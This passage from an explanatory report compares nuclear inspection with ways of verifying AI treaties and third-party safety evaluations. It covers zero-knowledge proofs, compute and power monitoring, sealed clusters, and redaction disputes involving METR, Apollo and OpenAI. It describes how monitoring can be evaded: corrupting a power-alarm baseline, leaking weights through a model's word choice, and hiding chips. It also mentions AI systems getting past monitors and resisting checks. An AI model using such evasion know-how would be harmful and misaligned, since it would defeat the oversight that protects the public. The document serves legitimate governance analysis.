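Inspectors have also had to handle actual weapon designs. Most IAEA staff come from countries without nuclear weapons, and showing them a workable design could spread the ability to build a weapon. In Iraq and Libya, the agency therefore relied on a few specialists from nuclear-armed countries.

Access to sensitive documents can become a diplomatic question. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received the full text, while the ten elected members received a version without the material that might help someone make weapons.

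When Libya gave up its nuclear programme a year later, it handed over bomb designs it had bought from Khan's network. The agency sealed the documents in Libya in January 2004. An aircraft then took them to the United States, where they stayed under the agency's seal. This worked well for one set of papers, because the agency could still examine them and Libya no longer had them.

But the network had also made electronic copies. Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs in files belonging to a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government had the files destroyed under the agency's supervision, then discovered that its own prosecutors still had copies of some of them. Nobody could be sure of having found every copy, and in 2008 the agency warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to pass on.

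In 2006 the United States government carelessly published detailed information about building a nuclear bomb. The information was in some of the documents in a large captured Iraqi archive, which the government had put online so that the public could help analyse it. The government shut the site after weapons experts and IAEA officials raised concerns.

### Iran's accusations

Iran has long accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. After assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists from 2010 onwards, Iranian officials claimed that the agency had leaked the scientists' names. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran partly blamed a critical report the agency had published shortly before. Grossi replied that the report contained little new information and could not have caused the war. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency.

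The dispute continued in August 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that inspectors could not visit the bombed sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported his statement in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

In November Eslami accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Eslami was responding to President Trump's threat to attack another Iranian site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* (2026). A week later Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while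 it is under threat* (2026)).

The accusation against Grossi remains unproven. But Iran's adversaries can learn a lot from the agency without a leak. The United States sits on the Board of Governors, which lawfully receives reports on how much enriched uranium Iran has and what inspectors have seen at its sites. Journalists often obtain these confidential reports within hours.

Such a report might help an attacker choose targets, even though it wouldn't help anyone build a better centrifuge. The agency's rules work best when the host mainly fears that a competitor will copy its technology. They are much less reassuring to a government that expects an attack. The location of an important AI data centre could also be sensitive because it would help an attacker target the site.

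### Nuclear material and model weights

An inventory can show that 25 kilograms of uranium is missing from a plant, but it can't show that someone has copied a weights file, because the original is still there. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that each declared copy is the right model, but can't find undeclared copies by counting the declared ones. The chips that train and run models are more like uranium. They are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal, and a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones.

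A centrifuge design is more like a training recipe than a model's weights. Khan's information saved Pakistan a lot of work, but the country still needed factories, materials and years of effort. The agency can reasonably let a trusted person see a sensitive design. The same trust would not justify giving an AI inspector a copy of the weights, because a thief could use them much sooner.

Several practices from enrichment plants could still be useful.

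| Nuclear practice | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive designs stay on site under two seals | Training records stay with the developer, and the evaluator keeps a hash that would reveal any change | The evaluator still remembers what it reads |
| An agreed route through the cascade hall | An agreed set of tools, records and systems | The problem may lie elsewhere |
| Unannounced visits | Random checks of logs and running systems | A developer can change software in seconds |
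| A pass-or-fail measurement | A yes-or-no answer or a single score | Few tests have an agreed threshold |
| The state can refuse an inspector | The developer can refuse an evaluator | It may refuse the most capable ones |

The first, hashing the records, looks the most immediately useful. A hash takes almost no effort to make and reveals almost nothing about the records, but it would stop a developer from rewriting them before a later investigation. It wouldn't show that the records were accurate in the first place.

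The Hexapartite compromise worked because inspectors could specify exactly what they needed to see. An AI check with a similarly narrow purpose, such as confirming that a required monitoring system is running, could work the same way. A set inspection route would be as poorly suited as an enclave to looking for unexpected deception in a new model.

AI evaluators also lack the agency's powers. If a state blocks an inspection, the agency's Board can demand cooperation and report the state to the UN Security Council. An evaluator working under a contract can leave or, as far as the contract allows, complain publicly. Evaluators also lack inspectors' immunity, so a developer could sue them for revealing a secret while reporting a danger. A law protecting evaluators who report serious risks to a regulator would give them the most useful part of that immunity without excusing those who sell secrets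 to a rival.

The agency has the least authority over the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China. These states choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspection. A non-nuclear state can also withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine fuel, without giving the agency classified information about them. The most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies, and both countries' armed forces want to use AI. An AI treaty that copied these exemptions could leave out the developers it most needed to cover.

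Negotiators would also have to work faster on AI than they did on centrifuges. After a decade of deadlock, the six countries spent more than two years reaching their compromise, but they could expect the plants it covered to run for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Inspection rules would last longer if they covered chips, records and security procedures, and left the tests for each new model to a technical body that could revise them quickly.

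## How could rival states inspect each other's AI without learning to copy it?

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can do their job without examining a centrifuge. Dismantling nuclear warheads under a treaty would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a container was a real warhead without learning its design, which the owner must hide. An AI treaty could pose a similar problem, because inspectors might have to confirm how a rival trained a model without learning enough to train one like it.

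No treaty provides for rival states to inspect each other's AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed at a summit in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that ways of checking compliance could let the two governments agree on more. But the United States already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through customer accounts, so it would be wary of giving Chinese inspectors more access than customers have.

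### Information barriers

The gamma rays from a warhead's plutonium reveal its composition, and neutrons fired through the warhead would reveal its shape. An information barrier keeps most of this from the inspectors by enclosing the detector and a computer in a box that shows only a result, such as a green or red light.

Both sides have to trust the box: the host wants to be sure that it leaks no secrets, and the inspectors want to be sure that its green light comes from a real measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the box will probably stay with the host before an inspection, so the host could tamper with it. If the inspectors kept it instead, the host would worry that they had hidden a recorder inside.

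The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted to place plutonium from their weapons under international monitoring while its shape was still secret. The Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the agency's normal inspections could not handle material still tied to weapons programmes. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, says that much of the technical work in the first five years went into inventing a measurement that would satisfy both sides.

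The resulting design gave yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was at least an agreed amount. The project held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), but ended when politics in Washington and Moscow changed. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

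A host that knows the thresholds can use them to cheat. Suppose a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the test requires at least 2 (both figures are invented). The host could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass.

### A warhead test that never records the design

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so a faulty barrier could expose the secret. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that avoids recording the secret. It compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

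A machine fires neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the design. Each neutron a detector registers leaves a bubble in it. Before the test, the host, who knows the image, secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. Suppose that total is 1,000 and there are three detectors. In the fake below, someone has replaced a dense part with a less dense one, so more neutrons reach the second detector.

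| Detector | Preload | Count from a genuine warhead | Total | Count from the fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. They learn nothing about the design from a reading of 1,000 everywhere, because any design would produce that reading with the right preload.

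Real counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the count. For a total of 1,000 that is about 32, so 1,150 is nearly five standard deviations too high. This variation could also leak the design. If the host preloaded exactly 300 and 800 bubbles, the first total would vary by about 26 (the square root of 700) and the second by about 14 (the square root of 200). After enough tests, an inspector could work out the true counts from this difference. The preloads therefore have to vary randomly too, so that every total varies by about 32.

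The host could still try to preload a set of detectors to suit the fake. That set would hold 300, 650 and 500. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets, which should match, and the inspector decides on the spot which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A cheating host has to guess the inspector's choice. If the guess is right, both objects read 1,000 everywhere. If it is wrong, the reference warhead reads 850 at the second detector and the fake reads 1,150. Each round has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the fake, so the chance of catching it in five rounds is

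$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%.$$

In simulations of an earlier version, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* describes the first physical test, which used steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads and could tell the materials apart. According to Princeton University (2016), nobody had yet settled how to do this safely with a real warhead.

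The test shows only that objects match. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, that a row of empty containers would pass if the reference were empty too. Inspectors therefore need a reference they have good reason to trust, perhaps a warhead taken from a deployed missile, and have to keep track of it from then on.

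A failed test can also give away the design. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detectors would show only the preloads, and anyone could work out the design by subtracting 300, 800 and 500 from 1,000. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggest photographing the detectors straight after the test without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they contain no secrets. The inspectors use the film to check that the host hasn't altered the detectors.

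### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI

The warhead test borrows from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For AI, the statement might be that a particular model scored 62 per cent on a particular set of questions. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that ties it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the questions and proves that the committed weights produced the answers.

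Most of the calculation consists of multiplying large matrices. To check a claim that $AB = C$ without repeating the multiplication, an inspector can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the test about 300 million. A wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail the test. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar tests to numbers that stay hidden from the inspector. As with the neutron detectors, the random choice must come after the host has committed itself.

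Checking a proof takes much less time than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving the 500,000 exchanges in the earlier example evaluation would take one machine about six years. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same evaluation of a trillion-weight model would take about 880 machine-years. Ten thousand machines could do that in a month, which would be very expensive but possible.

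The faster method in the same paper checks only a random sample of the calculation, which takes 12 milliseconds. But each proof contains about 3.4 megabytes, including some of the model's real activations and weights. If half of that is weights, stored at two bytes each, about 8,000 non-overlapping proofs would expose all of Llama-2-7B. Rival states couldn't use this method under an AI treaty without some way to hide the samples.

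Training is harder to prove than a single run of a model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The proof took 249 seconds for one training example on a model with 13 billion weights, and the commitments took another 554. At that rate, a million examples would take about 25 years on one GPU. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) also reaches 13 billion weights, but it estimates the total time by adding up separate measurements of each operation and doesn't report one continuous proof of a whole training run. The enclave tests described earlier handled a model 57 times as large.

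Even if a proof took no extra computation, it would cover only the calculation that the developer chose to prove. The developer could have a stronger model that it never committed to, much as a host could present empty containers and keep its warheads elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods can prove that a computation took place, but not that no other computation did. A proof also can't show that the questions were good or that the model answered them as well as it could.

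### What the treaty proposals would let inspectors see

To rule out secret training, inspectors would have to account for all of a state's advanced chips. The main proposals since 2024 mostly try to do this, and they differ in how much they reveal.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspections similar to those in traditional arms control. Inspectors would compare the identifiers on chips with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and examine training records. They might stay at a site permanently. This would be thorough, but a rival would want to copy the training records.

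Later proposals try to keep people away from such material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Harack and colleagues propose running checks on secret data in a data centre that both sides would build and guard on neutral ground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict large-scale training. It suggests slowing the connections between chips so that people could use existing models but not easily train big new ones.

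*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, and three included re-running samples of declared work.

| Evidence | What inspectors would receive | What a rival could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power use | Serial numbers, locations, meter readings | The size of the data centre and when it is busy | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work |
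| Network traffic | Data passing between chips or leaving the building | Possibly weights, training data and users' messages | Work whose results stay inside |
| Hashed logs | Short strings and times | How much activity there is, and when | Whether the work was allowed, until somebody checks the data |
| Samples re-run in a sealed cluster | A pass or fail for each sample | Very little, if the seal holds | Cheating too rare to turn up in the samples |

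Power readings reveal the least about a model, yet they can expose hidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one Nvidia GPU drew over 23.4 hours. Software learned the pattern of current during permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

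At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings somehow. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and showed that an operator could sabotage the method. Adding 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording used to set the alarm's threshold made one kind of hidden training undetectable.

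Hashes could give inspectors a fuller record without showing them the contents. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It copies the light in the optical fibre with a passive splitter, which contains no electronics. The inspectors' processor hashes the data and sends out only the hashes, on a line the host can watch. The host keeps the data, and the inspectors can later demand a check of the data behind any hash. With 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand.

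Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet tested a complete device, and their design would still let a host leak a lot of data by hiding it in a model's choice of words, at perhaps a tenth of a bit per token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's outputs exactly reproducible would reduce the leak, because a check could then detect any word the model would not normally have chosen.

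### Sealed clusters

Someone eventually has to compare the hashes with the real data. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a scheme in which the host sends the model, the prompt and anything else needed into a sealed room in its own data centre. Each side has a computer there, and both computers get a copy. The inspectors' computer repeats the work, checks that the result has the right hash and that the treaty allows the work, and sends out a signed verdict. The host reads everything that leaves the room.

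If 300 random samples all pass, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the work breaks the rules, however large the data centre is.

The sealed room depends less on chip makers than an enclave does. Someone with physical access and cheap equipment can break an enclave's secrecy. The room relies on walls, guards and control of every cable. Both sides can inspect these, although neither can be certain it has found every hidden transmitter.

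Harack and colleagues suggest putting a cluster on neutral ground, which would make it harder for the host to tamper with the check. They also suggest encrypting everything that leaves the facility with keys from both sides, so that neither can read it alone. But the weights would have to travel to the neutral site, and the neutral country could seize the machines in a crisis. The host's own building looks safer for weights and training data, as it does for an enclave, and the inspecting side could guard its computer there day and night.

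### Checking a limit on training, step by step

Suppose a treaty bans any training run above $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations unless both sides approve it. A developer declares a run on 20,000 chips that lasted 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the developer says it achieved 40 per cent of that. The total is

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25},$$

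which is under the limit. A check could go like this:

1. Before the run, the state declares its chips and inspectors count them. The number and the address would help a competitor judge the state's capacity, or help an attacker choose a target.
2. Inspectors fit power meters, trace the cables and seal unused connections. They see how the developer arranges and cools its machines, and a dishonest inspector could plant a bug.
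3. During the run, the developer saves the state of the training every hour and publishes a hash of it, with hashes of the code and data. The hashes reveal almost nothing, but a gap would show that the run had stopped and restarted.
4. The developer declares the total. This reveals the size of the run, and the 40 per cent reveals how good its engineers are at keeping chips busy.
5. Inspectors pick 60 of the 2,160 hours at random, and the developer loads the saved states, code and data for those hours into the sealed cluster. This is the most dangerous step, because the room now contains almost everything a rival would need to copy the model.
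6. The cluster repeats the work and reports whether each hour matches. A pass reveals little. After a failure, the inspectors will want an explanation, which may involve the training method.
7. The host wipes the cluster and keeps or destroys the drives. A single overlooked drive could contain the weights.

If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the hours, 60 samples would include at least one falsified hour about 95 per cent of the time. But even if every sample matched, that would show only that the declared work was real, not what the chips did with the other 60 per cent of their capacity. If the developer had used 65 per cent, it would have broken the limit. The power meters would need to be good enough to detect the difference, and Baker and colleagues say that estimating how fully chips can be used, and how that use appears on a meter, is still an unsolved problem.

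If the cluster has 200 chips, it needs 100 hours to repeat one hour of work by 20,000 chips, so repeating all 60 one-hour samples would take 250 days. Shortening the samples to one minute would cut the total to about four days, but the developer would have to save the full state of its training every minute. Alternatively, the inspectors could repeat the samples on the main data centre, but this would interrupt its other work.

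Hashes are also too strict for this comparison. A smaller cluster adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and therefore the hash. The cluster would have to compare the weights themselves and allow small differences, within a limit both sides would need to agree on.

### Who should inspect?

A government would trust its own inspectors most, and they would be highly motivated both to find violations and to learn the other country's methods. The IAEA's bomb-design specialists came from countries that already had the bomb, so they had less to learn. American and Chinese developers know enough to understand each other's methods but could still benefit from them. The country that is behind would gain more from the visits, so equal access would pose a greater risk to the country that is ahead.

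Inspectors from neutral countries have less use for a training recipe. But most of these countries have few people who know how to train a frontier model, and an inspector whose country has no frontier developer could still sell what they learned to either rival state.

An international body could vet its staff, employ them for long enough to become loyal to it, and discipline them for leaks. Staff on loan from governments would undermine these safeguards, as happened when the United States spied through the UN's inspections of Iraq. The body would also need to limit what it told its member states, since the rivals would probably sit on its board.

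Automated inspectors can examine more material than other inspectors and retain less of it, provided that both sides can confirm that the data was erased. However, Harack and colleagues note that software can only check rules that people have expressed as operations on data. "No run above $10^{26}$ operations" is much easier to express this way than "no dangerous research". According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may also be very difficult to design checks that would withstand a highly capable AI working for the other side.

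A treaty could divide the work according to what each job reveals. Rivals could count chips, trace cables and guard the sealed room, since none of this requires seeing a model. Machines could check the weights and training data, and a small neutral panel could review the few results that the machines couldn't settle. Interviews with engineers are harder to assign, because engineers can easily reveal their methods when answering questions about compliance. The interviewers should probably be neutral as well.

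### Hidden sites

All these precautions apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed in the example, 10,000 hidden chips would pass the limit of $10^{26}$ operations in about 290 days.

The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large facilities only and identified sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced far more, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Governments with spies and access to sales records could do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more still have no known owner.

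New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and would then only have to find the existing ones. But they conclude that finding hidden sites becomes impractical as dangerous training requires fewer chips. More intrusive inspections at declared sites would expose more secrets without helping to find hidden chips, so a treaty might do better to focus on tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

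### Untrusted chips

A state may suspect that its rival, or its rival's chip maker, has built a secret function into the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which found no single technique that is enough against a highly capable adversary. Harack and colleagues say that examining the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that enclaves on AI chips still need research before regulators could rely on them to verify what a developer is running.

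Much of the monitoring equipment can avoid this problem. A fibre splitter has no chip in it, and each side can use its own processor to check the other's hashes. Where both sides must trust the same chip, they could make a simple one together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of concentrated work, compared with several years to put new security features into the chips themselves. The sealed cluster is still the hard part because it needs fast processors with access to the weights, so each side would have to rely on the room to contain the other's machine.

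### Hosts that stall

A host could declare every awkward record too secret to load into the cluster, then argue about it for months. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign of a violation. The draft treaty goes further by requiring the owner to switch off a set of chips if the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about what they are doing. Inspectors must then keep confirming that the chips are off, which reveals almost nothing about a model.

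Switching chips off also makes delay expensive for the host. If 20,000 chips could each earn $2 an hour (an invented price), each day they stayed off during a dispute would cost the host nearly $1 million. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching chips off as a last resort because it ends their permitted uses along with the forbidden ones.

The rule would do much less to deter a host that had already finished a forbidden run and copied the model elsewhere. An inspecting state could also abuse the rule by demanding secrets it didn't need, hoping its rival would refuse and have to shut down.

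## Who decides what stays secret, and can secrecy defeat the check?

A treaty could let inspectors shut down chips when a host claims that everything is secret, but an evaluator working under a contract has no such power. The developer chooses what the evaluator sees and usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes, so rules meant to stop capability leaks can also hide unfavorable findings.

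### What a developer can remove

Anthropic's terms for METR's reviews changed during 2026. In October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed some wording but no conclusions. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced the same month, it can no longer veto METR's reports but can still require redactions in set categories. METR may say whether it thinks those redactions are justified.

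At OpenAI, the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Two of its evaluators have published further details.

| Work | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said |
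| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research calls the right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency". This is useful, but it can't replace the evidence. If Apollo reports that OpenAI removed the evidence supporting a reassuring conclusion, readers know to be more cautious but can't tell how much more.

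The ban on results about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these terms. Transluce will study at least one such model, and the public won't learn what it finds, even though a developer's own use of unreleased models is one of evaluators' main worries. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Redactions are often harmless. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions from its 2025 report on GPT-5 covered some details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* similarly stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

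### The examples Anthropic withheld

In the October review, the missing material did matter. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

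METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have overestimated one of the main safeguards. This didn't change METR's verdict, which rested on the models' limited abilities. But as models improve, the case for safety will depend more on monitoring, and the same redactions would do more damage.

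A developer can create this problem without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose an evaluator describes 20 attempts to get past a monitor, ten of which succeed. The developer removes eight of the successes because the details would help an attacker. The published report contains 12 attempts, two of them successful, so a monitor that failed half the time appears to fail one time in six. The developer could correct this by stating how many successes it removed, which would help an attacker very little.

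METR has also found problems by checking the material behind a published summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about this, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since.

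### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

In November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

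Since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, outsiders can't judge whether "about twice" is the best reading of it. They have to trust METR, as well as Anthropic's claim that the evidence could help its rivals.

The wording of Anthropic's own report is harder to defend on those grounds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two, while its private central estimate was only just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

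The public statement may have been true, but it left out the doubt, and the words "roughly two" would not have helped a rival build a better model. The doubt also mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

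### Apollo's complaint

Redaction limits what an evaluator can publish, but a developer can also limit what the evaluator sees, as Apollo Research says OpenAI has done. In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of its assessment as "one part of one model's training". That is much narrower than the access OpenAI had described in November.

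Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen said discussions were still going on and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence them. Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, sided with Apollo and said the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

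The two accounts may be partly compatible if OpenAI meant to begin with one part of one model and add more later. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe its limits, the public heard about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement rather than in a final report months later. But Chen's response suggests that an evaluator that uses this right may lose some goodwill, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back might keep quiet.

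### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case. OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

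Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

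The published evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. OpenAI may know of serious violations that it can't describe without exposing more secrets or inviting a lawsuit, and an employee who works with evaluators could leak something important. But other employees who do this work now have reason to share less than the rules allow, especially if they are unsure what the rules are. A written list of what these employees may share, which the company and the evaluator agree on beforehand, would protect both the employees and the company.

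OpenAI's newer programme uses a list of approved people instead. NPR reports that if an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on it. The rule protects employees who are on the list, but nobody can use Apollo to report a problem discreetly.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling certain people about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in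 damage, in a single incident. It also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53, for instance by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

This part of the law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. Evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who tells one about a weakness is not protected by this provision, even if the evaluator is there to find weaknesses. The provision also doesn't cover the evaluator's own staff, because the developer doesn't employ them. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, is broader and covers people who work for a company's contractors.

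SB 53 also limits redaction. Developers can redact the safety documents they must publish, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. "Trade secrets" is a broad category, but an investigator could later compare the published version with the full text.

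Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must keep it secure. These rules make it harder for a developer to refuse to share information by citing secrecy. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the Commission's AI Office full reports on their most capable models, unless national security law requires redactions. They also agree to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

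The American government's tests are harder to follow. In late 2024 the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the government has published little about how the voluntary vetting scheme of June 2026 works. The Trade Secrets Act restricts what the officials involved can disclose, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information from people who request it. The public may therefore learn only what the developer chooses to announce about a government test.

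### Which secrets deserve strong protection?

Most of these rules protect commercial secrets and dangerous ones in much the same way. One could argue that only information that spreads capabilities deserves strong protection, meaning that a developer can keep it out of public reports indefinitely. The argument has four premises:

1. Secrecy makes a safety check less useful, because outsiders can't test its conclusions.
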